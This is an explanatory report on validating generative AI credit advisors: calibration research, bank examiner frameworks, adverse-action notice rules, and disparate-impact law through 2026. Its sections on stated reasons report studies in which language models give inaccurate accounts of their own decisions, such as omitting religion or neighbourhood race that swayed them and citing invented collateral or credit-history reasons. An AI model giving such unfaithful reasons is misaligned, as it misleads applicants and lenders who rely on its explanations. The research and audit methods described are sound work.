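Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 language models against known outcomes in US Census Bureau data. They turned survey records into short written descriptions of people and asked the models questions about them. In the main experiment, the models judged from ten characteristics whether each of 160,000 people earned more than $50,000 a year. None of the models had special training for the task. For comparison, the researchers fitted a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to 1.5 million other records.

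The researchers obtained scores in two ways. In one, they offered the model two answers, A and B, and used the probabilities it assigned to the two letters as its next token. In the other, they asked the model to state a probability. To measure calibration, they sorted people into ten bands by score, found the gap in each band between the average score and the actual share of high earners, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more people. By this measure, the lender with 80 defaults among 1,000 loans scored at 5% has an error of 0.03.

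| Model | Calibration error, choosing A or B | Calibration error, stating a number | AUC, choosing A or B | AUC, stating a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned for instructions | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned for instructions | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | n/a | 0.79 | n/a |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | n/a | 0.90 | n/a |

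Most of the language models ranked people better than the logistic regression did, without being given any labelled records, but their percentages were often far off. With the A-or-B question, the models tuned to follow instructions were generally overconfident and gave many scores near 0 or 1, even when the descriptions left a lot of doubt. For GPT-4o mini, changing the form of the question cut the calibration error from 24 percentage points to 5 on the same people. A validator therefore has to test the model together with the exact question. If a lender later rewords the question, it is no longer using the system it validated.

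On each of the five tasks Cruz and colleagues tried, at least one language model was very well calibrated, but not always the same one. They concluded that evaluators will probably always need some data for the task at hand. A model can also be well calibrated on average but wrong about particular groups. In the worst case the paper shows, a model gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same real chance of a high income.

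The 17 models are several generations old, so their error rates do not show how well current models are calibrated. The task was also easier to check than lending, because a person's income is already set when the survey is taken, while a default would happen only after the loan is made. The method is still useful, and a lender could apply it to a current model and its own loans.

Back-testing requires data from a period that the model's builders did not use, but the builders of a language model may have used almost everything published until a few months before its release. Suppose a lender tests a 2026 model on loans from 2022, and one file names an employer that went bankrupt in 2024. The model may rate that borrower as high risk because its training text included news of the bankruptcy, which no loan officer could have known about in 2022. Removing names and dates from the files would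 help, but the model would still contain general information about how the economy developed. The lender can avoid this problem by recording the model's predictions for new loans and waiting two years, but the supplier may have withdrawn the model by then.

### What examiners ask banks to show

Banks rarely publish their validation reports, so the best public evidence about generative systems comes from bank examiners. This evidence shows what examiners may ask for, which is not necessarily what banks do. Regulators have begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, that these agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document lists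 and risk tiers for examiners.

The most detailed federal document is a framework that the OCC (2026) issued to its examiners in November. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", the name adopted in a recent executive order, and mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Examiners may check whether a bank has documented what a system is for, what it is not for, and when a person must review its output. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some principles of model validation may still be useful, but that the bank can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work, for example because outputs vary from run to run or a supplier continuously updates the model. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

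This description of the problem is reasonable, but it contains no test that a credit page could pass or fail. Calibration lets a validator compare actual defaults with expected ones, such as 80 against 50. The framework suggests that banks set performance thresholds, but it gives no equivalent measure for a recommendation in prose. It also sets no enforceable standards, as Morrison Foerster points out.

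The framework is more helpful on which systems deserve the most attention. The OCC suggests classifying them by the consequences of failure and by how much of the decision they take over, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple program authorized to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. But the classification depends heavily on how the lender describes the system. A lender could call the loan officer's page drafting assistance because the officer makes the decision, but if officers nearly always follow the page's recommendation, its consequences are those of a credit decision.

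A bank that rents its model from a supplier can still do some checks. In 2011 the OCC advised banks using bought-in models to ask the supplier for evidence about design, data and testing, and then to check performance against their own outcomes. Where the code was secret, they were to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with other models. The supplier of a general-purpose model may be unable to provide evidence about mortgage lending, because it did not design the model for that. The bank can do the other checks itself. For example, it can submit the same file with the letter moved from the beginning to the end and see whether the recommendation changes.

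Commentators disagree about whether this is enough. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The American Banker article on unanswered questions accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement, even though examiners will still ask each bank how it tests these models. The November framework partly meets this objection for national banks, but each bank must still invent its own measures.

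The OCC said in April that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but it is not clear whether they have done so. Such a request collects comments, so it would not give banks a validation method.

### Making the advisor do less

A lender could avoid many of these problems by narrowing the advisor's task. It could fix the model version, the question and the format of the file, and require every page to end with "approve", "decline" or "refer". The recommendation would then be a category that the lender could check against old loans.

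Suppose the lender runs the narrowed advisor on 2,000 loans it made some years ago. The advisor recommends declining 200 of them, of which 24 (12%) defaulted. Of the other 1,800, 72 (4%) defaulted. If the test is free of the problem with dates, the recommendation clearly distinguishes riskier loans from safer ones. But the lender cannot check the advisor's calibration, because "decline" is not a probability. Whether a 12% risk is too high depends on the interest rate and how much loss the lender is willing to accept, so someone would have to define "decline" before anyone could judge whether it was correct.

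The lender would also have validated only the recommendation at the end of the page. The officer reads the four paragraphs above it too, and those may persuade the officer of something false even when the recommendation is sound. Some statements in them can be checked against known answers, such as the applicant's income of $84,000 or the claim that a $320,000 loan is about 3.8 times that income. A reviewer could validate these statements by counting the errors in a few hundred pages. The count would not cover the sentence that calls her freelance income unstable, because that is a judgment about facts that may all be correct.

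If the lender narrows the task to estimating a default probability, it loses most of its reason for using a generative model. In the experiment by Cruz and colleagues, XGBoost was better than every language model at both ranking and calibration, and a lender with a long record of mortgages has plenty of data to train it. The case for language models is stronger where records are scarce. Cruz and colleagues cite earlier work in which a tuned language model beat standard statistical methods with only tens or hundreds of training examples, which might be all a lender has for an unusual type of business loan.

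A more promising compromise leaves the prediction to the score and has the generative model answer limited questions about documents that the score cannot use. The model could read the applicant's letter and list her clients, the length of each contract and the months without income. An officer can check every item against the letter, and if the items improve predictions, the lender can add them to the score and validate the combined score in the usual way. But the officer then gets a table of facts and has to weigh them, which is the work the page was supposed to save.

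Limiting an advisor to questions with checkable answers is a bigger drawback when the advisor serves consumers. A supplier could restrict its chatbot to questions such as what an applicant's monthly payment would be or whether she meets a lender's published criteria. She would get accurate answers to those, but if she asked whether to apply now, the chatbot would not answer, and she could ask another one within a minute.

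## Adverse-action notices and the reasons a model gives

Validation can show how often a lender's model is wrong across thousands of loans, but an applicant who has been refused needs to know why the lender refused her. Congress gave applicants in the United States the right to find out in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. A lender can nearly always work out its reasons from a risk score. Identifying them is much harder when a generative model has written a page recommending refusal.

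### What a lender must tell an applicant

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. If the lender refuses her and its notice leaves out the specific principal reasons, it must tell her that she has 60 days to request them. The common answers that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the passing score are not specific enough.

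The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender based the refusal on a scoring system, it can list only factors that the system scored. It must include every principal factor, even one whose connection to creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of her car. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB thinks listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

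Lenders can adapt the sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which include checklists of common reasons. But ticking the closest item does not satisfy the rule if the lender used a different factor, according to an official comment reproduced on the regulations site CustomsMobile. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

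Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use the notice's legislative history to identify two of its purposes, deterring discrimination and exposing errors. Legislators also wanted to help applicants improve their chances next time. An inaccurate reason defeats all three purposes. The applicant might spend a year paying off a card that didn't affect the decision, or never check the record that did, and a lender could hide a discriminatory reason behind an innocent one.

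The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. In the 2022 circular, quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency told lenders that having technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" was no excuse. The 2023 circular covered the proper use of the sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

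The withdrawal of the 2023 circular did not end the duty to give reasons. That duty comes from the statute the circular cites (Justia, 2024), which the CFPB cannot withdraw. Shanklin and colleagues add that a 2026 rule, which removed the test behind disparate-impact claims from Regulation B, left the notice duties unchanged. A lender with an opaque model still owes accurate reasons, although the CFPB no longer has a document that states this directly.

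### Reasons from a scorecard

Suppose the applicant also tries a second lender, which uses a simple points scorecard. The maximum score is 675 and the cutoff is 620. She loses 45 points for high credit utilisation, because her card balances are close to their limits, 30 for the missed payment eighteen months ago, and 10 for a short credit history. Her score is

675 − 45 − 30 − 10 = 590

so the lender refuses her. Ranked by points lost, its reasons are utilisation, the late payment and, some way behind, her short history.

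She can act on these reasons. Paying down her cards could recover 45 points and raise her score to 635. If the late payment was the bank's mistake, correcting it would bring her to 620, which is just enough. A longer history alone would only get her to 600.

Even here the lender must choose whom to compare her with. Counting points lost from the maximum compares her with a perfect applicant. The CFPB's example methods use the average applicant, either among everyone who applied or among those who scored at or slightly above the cutoff. Suppose the applicants who just passed had an average score of 625.

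| Factor | Points she lost | Average lost by applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Recent late payment | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Short credit history | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Total | 85 | 50 | 35 |

Now the late payment comes first, and her short credit history is no longer a reason, because applicants who passed had lost more points for theirs. The CFPB accepts other methods if they give results substantially similar to those of its examples. A notice that listed utilisation and the late payment would fit both calculations, but if it also listed her short history, it would fit only one.

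### Conflicting tests of accuracy

On a scorecard, the points for each factor add up. In more complicated models, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so lenders need a way to divide responsibility for the score among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It starts with the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, in every possible order. A factor's share is the average change in the score when it switches, and the factors with the largest shares become the reasons on the notice.

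For a scorecard, this gives the same answer as subtraction, and the answer likewise depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile near the cutoff, because a notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, not why she fell short of its better customers.

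Reasons are harder to assign when factors interact. In their example, a short history and high utilisation together add 4 to the total *z* in a logistic model, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either listed reason would. If that figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

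Faithfulness, in computer science, is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what caused the model's output. One common measure, sufficiency, is whether the model gives the same answer when only the stated factors are kept. Another, comprehensiveness, is whether the answer changes when those factors are removed. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a recent late payment or high utilisation, and an applicant has both. A notice that lists only the late payment does well on sufficiency, because the late payment alone would lead to refusal, but badly on comprehensiveness, because high utilisation would still lead to refusal without it.

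Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third based on predicting changes in the score, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that an explanation's purpose must determine which measure to use. This seems right, but Regulation B leaves much of that choice to the lender, who can pick the measure that makes its notices look best.

### Reasons for a generated recommendation

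Suppose the first lender's score of 5% is low enough to pass, but the generated page recommends declining, citing the applicant's unstable freelance income, and the loan officer declines. The lender could take its reason from the text of the page, from whatever made the model recommend declining, or from what the officer considered, and these may all differ.

Under Regulation B, the answer depends on whether the model counts as a statistically sound scoring system. Such a system must rest on data comparing creditworthy applicants with others, and the lender must validate it. The CFPB classifies every other way of evaluating applicants as "judgmental", and a general-purpose generative model almost certainly belongs in that category. Tuning it on the lender's old credit memos would not change this, because the memos record what officers wrote, not who repaid.

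In a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If she passed the scoring stage but failed the judgmental stage, the reasons must come from the judgmental stage. So if the officer read the bank statements and the letter and concluded that her income was unstable, the notice can give that reason, regardless of what caused the model to produce its page.

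An officer who read only the model's page and followed it has reviewed hardly anything in the applicant's record. The general requirement of accuracy still applies, so the lender would probably have to find out what led the model to recommend refusal. Copying the reason from the page would be easier, but a plausible reason may not be the one behind the recommendation. Most underwriters would accept unstable income as a reason for refusing a freelancer, even if something else had produced the recommendation. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives (2026)*, a study of generated credit explanations, warns that fluency can make an ungrounded reason more persuasive than the correct one.

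Unlike a scorecard's output, a sampled recommendation depends partly on a random draw, which nobody would list as a reason on a notice. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the stated reasons can influence the recommendation, but they may still omit something else that influenced it.

The lender could instead test what makes refusal more likely. Suppose it runs the file through the model 100 times, and 30 of the responses recommend declining. When it removes the missed payment, only 12 do. When it restores the missed payment and replaces the freelance earnings with an equal salary, 29 do. The missed payment clearly matters, but "unstable income" is a poor description of the model's behaviour, however often the responses mention it. The test would cost little to run before refusing a $320,000 mortgage. The lender would still have to decide what baseline to compare the applicant with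 and how to divide effects that several factors produce together, and the test would explain only the model's recommendation, not the loan officer's judgment.

### Experiments on stated reasons

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven models from several companies. They produced versions of 2,500 synthetic loan applications that differed in one attribute. In one comparison, they changed a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where its decision flipped, it cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but wrote that other strengths outweighed the same ratio when it approved the loan.

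The 12.4% probably overstates how often the model hid its reasons. The researchers collected only one response for each version, so some decisions may have flipped by chance, and in those cases religion had no influence to report. But random flips would tend to cancel out, and a net difference of 3.7 points over 2,500 applications is very unlikely to be due to chance. The models also often disclosed what influenced them. Across the study's three tasks (loans, hiring and university admissions), most combinations of a model and an attribute that did not count as hidden biases were ruled out because the model had cited the attribute.

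*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested this by adding the information a model had said was missing. Small open models answered questions by choosing between short profiles, such as those of films, and explained why they had rejected one. If the stated reason was that a profile did not mention the director's death, for example, Rastogi added a sentence that did and asked again. In one design with three models, adding the missing fact made a switch to that profile more likely than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57).

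Some of the stated reasons therefore had an effect. But the result did not meet the study's statistical threshold with three other models, or when the original models had six options instead of four. Rastogi's strongest finding was that an irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when he added it to the rejected profile than to one the model had not mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. When a page lists missing tax returns as an objection, a lender could use the same method by adding the returns and checking whether the recommendation changes.

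A faithful reason can still be a poor guide to what the applicant should do. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) asked 20 models, including frontier ones, to explain refusals under rules for public benefits and computer access. Because the rules were exact, he could calculate whether changing the cited facts would reverse the refusal. In one case, a family had assets above the limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for refusal. A small model cited only the assets, so a family that reduced them and reapplied would be refused again.

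When several rules applied, the frontier models cited enough facts that changing them could reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of refusals, compared with 23% to 70% for open models of 8 to 21 billion parameters. With four or more independent reasons, the frontier average fell to 84%. Asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker models a great deal. In 37% of all the explanations that gave at least one reason in full, a person who fixed everything cited would still have been refused, so checking only that a reason is true doesn't catch these incomplete explanations.

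Arunkumar did not test credit decisions. On the scorecard above, fixing one of the two problems was enough, but many lenders also have rules that trigger automatic refusal, and an applicant who breaks two of them needs to know about both. Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision rules themselves. A lender can do that with a scorecard but not with a generated recommendation, which has no written rules behind it.

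### The same borrower in two neighbourhoods

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, examined decisions and reasons together, using real mortgage applications from five states. The records came from data that lenders reported for 2023 under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Lenders had refused all of the applications and coded their reasons under nine headings, such as debt-to-income ratio, collateral, credit history and "other".

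Each application came from a census tract (a small statistical neighbourhood) with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers copied each one and replaced the neighbourhood details with those of a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income, which produced 8,373 matched pairs. The borrower's income, debts and loan stayed the same. Using four prompts, they asked four models to approve or deny each version and to choose reasons from the nine codes, and collected 267,936 answers.

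They analysed the results separately for each state and group, which makes 15 combinations per model. With no anti-bias instruction, the models gave these results:

| Model | Average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points | Combinations with significantly more refusals for minority tracts | Combinations with significantly more reasons for minority tracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
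| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The largest gap was 20.6 points, in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic tracts but only 34.0% of the same applications when the tract was shown as White. Agarwal and colleagues call the neighbourhood's composition a proxy for race. Legally it is closer to race itself, since the CFPB's definitions forbid treating an applicant worse because of the race of people who live near the property.

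A reviewer who looked only at Mistral's decisions would have found almost no difference between the minority and White versions of the loan applications. The researchers compared reasons using pairs in which a model had refused both versions. For Hispanic tracts in New York, Mistral gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority version and 2.56 for the White version, and it chose "other" in 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the White versions. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority tracts in 13 combinations, although the loan was the same proportion of the property's value in both versions. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, which had extra training on financial text, cited credit history more often for minority tracts in seven combinations, although the prompt contained no credit history.

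These reasons are plausible, but they cannot be the true reasons for the difference, since only the neighbourhood had changed. The list had no code for this, so a model that refused someone because of her neighbours had to choose a wrong reason or "other". Agarwal and colleagues treat "other" as the worst answer because an applicant cannot contest it, and a notice that gave only that reason would almost certainly break Regulation B. But "other" may have been the least inaccurate code available.

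The other three prompts were meant to reduce bias. Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but slightly increased Qwen's. Giving the models the role of a fair-lending examiner increased the gap for both Llama models. A general instruction to be fair and obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 points to 6.8. With that instruction, models chose "other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 35 of 60 combinations across the four models, up from 20. The instruction seems to have made some models vaguer, whereas a notice requires specific reasons.

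These are small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far behind the frontier, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about the systems a large lender would rent today. The researchers also used a prompt format that three of the models were not trained on, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions. The files lacked the credit scores a real underwriter would have, and they stated the percentage of minority residents, which is an unusually direct racial cue. These limitations don't affect the method, which a lender could apply to its own advisor by changing the neighbourhood and comparing the reasons as well as the recommendations.

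### Notices in Colorado and the European Union

Regulation B covers only credit. From 1 January 2027, Colorado's act will also require a notice after an adverse outcome in the other fields it covers, such as jobs, housing and health care, if an automated system materially influenced the decision. Deployers will have 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. They must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer and the kinds of personal data it used, and how to correct that data or ask a human to reconsider the decision.

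Under Regulation B, the applicant learns that her income counted against her, but not that software wrote the recommendation. Colorado's act requires notice about the software but does not expressly require the principal reasons, so a job applicant may never learn what counted against him. The attorney general's rules could narrow this difference. Lenders can combine the two notices, because a federal credit notice satisfies the Colorado act if it also contains what the act requires.

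Colorado's right to correct data is also a poor match for generated text, because it covers factual errors but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The applicant could use it to correct a page that gave her income as $48,000 instead of $84,000, but not to correct the word "unstable".

European law comes closer to requiring an explanation of how the system reached its result. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to the automated decisions covered by Article 22 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand,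 of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be sufficient, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrets must submit them to a court or regulator, which weighs them against her rights.

A lender could produce that kind of explanation for a generated page by changing the file and rerunning the model, even though it could not usefully describe the model's inner workings. The right would not help her if the officer had made a genuine decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, written partly for such cases, entitles people to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, even when a person makes the decision. This combines parts of Colorado's notice and Regulation B's, but it depends on the same list of high-risk uses whose duties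 lawmakers have postponed to December 2027.

### Applicants who never apply

These rights apply only after someone else makes a decision about the applicant, so they don't help her if the chatbot on her phone persuades her to wait a year before applying.

The result can be different if the chatbot belongs to a lender. Under Regulation B, an inquiry becomes an application when the lender evaluates information about the consumer, decides to decline and tells her so, whatever she asked. If the lender's chatbot told her that it would not approve a mortgage because of her missed payment, the lender would have refused an application and owe her a notice. If the chatbot only explained the lender's general policies, the lender would not owe her one. Advice that people in her position "often do better by waiting" is harder to classify, and a lender that wanted to avoid sending notices would have good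 reason to prefer that wording.

The CFPB treats businesses that regularly refer people to lenders as creditors for the bans on discrimination and on discouraging applications, but not for the notice rules. A referral service that persuaded someone not to apply might break one of those bans, but it would not have to send that person a notice explaining its reasons.

The chatbot will usually give her reasons anyway, in more detail than "length of residence", and she can ask it to explain them. But no rule like Regulation B's requires those reasons to be accurate, and they depend on what she typed. If a bank has wrongly reported a second missed payment she doesn't know about, a lender's notice could lead her to the mistake. A chatbot that has never seen her credit report could not, and the mistake would still be there when she applied a year later.

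## Disparate-impact testing when generated text feeds a decision

An applicant can learn from an accurate notice why a lender refused her, but not whether the same reason excludes one group much more often than another. Suppose a lender's model marks down freelance income, and women in its market freelance more often than men. Every woman it refuses could receive a truthful notice and still not see the pattern, which disparate-impact testing could reveal.

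### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

Disparate-impact doctrine comes from employment law. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company whose diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection to the jobs. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine's burdens of proof into Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination.

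*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out how a disparate-impact case proceeds. A worker must first show that a practice produces different outcomes for different groups, such as hiring men disproportionately. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that shows this can still lose if it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves the same purpose with a smaller difference between groups.

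A disparate-impact test of the freelance rule would start with the gap between men's and women's approval rates. The lender might justify the rule with records showing that freelancers default more often. But if averaging two years of freelance income predicted default just as well and refused fewer women, the lender would have to use the average instead.

Disparate treatment is discrimination based on the protected characteristic itself. A lender that told its model to be stricter with women would be engaging in disparate treatment, even if approval rates came out equal. So would a lender that chose a neutral-looking rule because it would exclude women. Unlike disparate-impact plaintiffs, plaintiffs in these cases generally have to prove intent.

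### The four-fifths guideline

Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from white borrowers and 500 from Black borrowers, and approves 300 and 210 of them. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, and the ratio between them is

42 / 60 = 0.70

Four federal agencies adopted a guideline for hiring in 1978 under which a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is generally evidence of adverse impact. Fair-lending analysts have borrowed this threshold. To reach it, this lender would have needed to approve 30 more Black applicants, which would have raised their approval rate to 48%.

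The guideline is only a screen, partly because it ignores sample size. If the lender had approved six of ten white applicants and four of ten Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.67, but a gap at least that large would arise about half the time even if every applicant had the same 50% chance of approval. If each group had 1,000 applicants and the approval rates were 90% and 80%, the ratio would be 0.89, well above the guideline's threshold. But the lender would have refused the second group twice as often, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance in samples of that size.

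Under the 1978 guidelines, smaller differences may count as adverse impact. A low ratio doesn't settle a case, because the business justification and the search for alternatives come afterwards.

### The law at the end of 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so this order's effect varies by field.

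The biggest change is in credit, where Regulation B had said since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test", its name for disparate impact, to apply to creditworthiness decisions. In a rule effective 21 July 2026, the CFPB removed that passage and wrote that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, notes that lenders are still barred from using neutral criteria as intentional proxies for protected characteristics. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), discrimination claims will now need evidence of intentional bias, such as emails. A model that nobody designed to discriminate leaves little evidence of intent. Consumer advocates told the bureau that requiring such evidence would be a particular obstacle as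 lenders rely more on AI.

The bureau mainly argues that the statute's text, unlike that of the Fair Housing Act, does not authorise the test, and that this outweighs lenders' and borrowers' reliance on the old rule. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the bureau also points out that the Supreme Court has never held that every antidiscrimination law allows disparate-impact claims. The fullest reply is *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, which now represents plaintiffs suing over the rule. It cites House and Senate committee reports that endorsed the test, 50 years of consistent interpretation, and several amendments in which Congress left that interpretation alone.

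The credit statute's wording favours the bureau. In 2015 the Supreme Court said that antidiscrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions. Title VII does this by mentioning practices that "adversely affect" an employee's status, but the credit statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics and has no similar phrase. The critics have much stronger evidence of what Congress intended. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge could side with either the bureau or its critics.

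Two lawsuits ask judges to do so. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Boston. Rouzer (2026) announced that suit for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

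Disparate-impact claims over mortgages survive under the Fair Housing Act because the Supreme Court upheld them in its 2015 decision, Inclusive Communities. The housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation in January, but it can't overturn the Court's interpretation. The woman seeking a $320,000 mortgage could therefore still challenge a rule that disproportionately excluded women. But the housing law, unlike the credit law, doesn't list age, marital status or receipt of public assistance. A mortgage rule that excluded older borrowers, or a credit card or car loan rule that excluded women, might now escape any federal disparate-impact claim.

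In employment, Title VII's disparate-impact provisions remain law, but federal agencies have largely stopped using them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, now prioritizes disparate treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the 1978 guidelines are inconsistent with Title VII. In October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027.

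The Justice Department would also treat hiring procedures as "presumptively job-related". Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* describes the objections of former agency leaders, who argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. Under the presumption, an employer could use a general-purpose AI model to screen applicants without first showing that the model's choices were related to job performance.

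Several states are moving in the other direction. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May, and fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights law, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. New Jersey adopted a detailed rule in December 2025 that covers home lending and, according to state officials, lenders' automated decision tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September to block the rule, claiming it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reported that no judge had yet ruled.

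### When the model makes the decision

Disparate-impact testing needs little adaptation when a generative model itself approves, refuses or ranks people. A lender can count approvals by group as it would for a risk score, and random variation between runs mostly averages out over a few thousand applications. Justifying a gap is harder. For a risk score, the lender can cite validation results, but it has no such evidence for a general-purpose model unless it has tested the model's recommendations on old loans.

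Researchers can also run paired tests, in which they submit the same file twice with one attribute changed. Donald Bowen and colleagues did this for mortgages in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025. They took real loan applications, varied the stated race and the credit score, and asked commercial models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and the gaps were largest for applicants with low credit scores. In the 2024 results, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap but only part of the interest-rate gap.

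A 2025 hiring audit, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gives reason to doubt that such an instruction works generally. It tested whether models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose to interview candidates whose résumés signalled different races and sexes. Anti-bias instructions worked in simple set-ups but failed when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, with Black candidates favoured over white candidates and women over men. Agarwal and colleagues found bias in the opposite direction in their mortgage experiment with small models, where a general fairness instruction widened one model's gap. All these models are now at least a generation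 old, so a lender has to measure the direction of bias in its own system instead of assuming it.

Paired tests are closer to tests of disparate treatment than of disparate impact. Suppose a model marks down freelance income equally for everybody. Changing the applicant's name from Maria to Mark wouldn't change the result, so a paired test would find no gap, even if the model refused far more women because more women freelanced. To find that gap, a lender has to compare approval rates using the files of real applicants. It needs both tests, because approval rates can also miss unequal treatment. A model might treat identical files differently by race, while differences between the groups' finances hide this in the overall rates.

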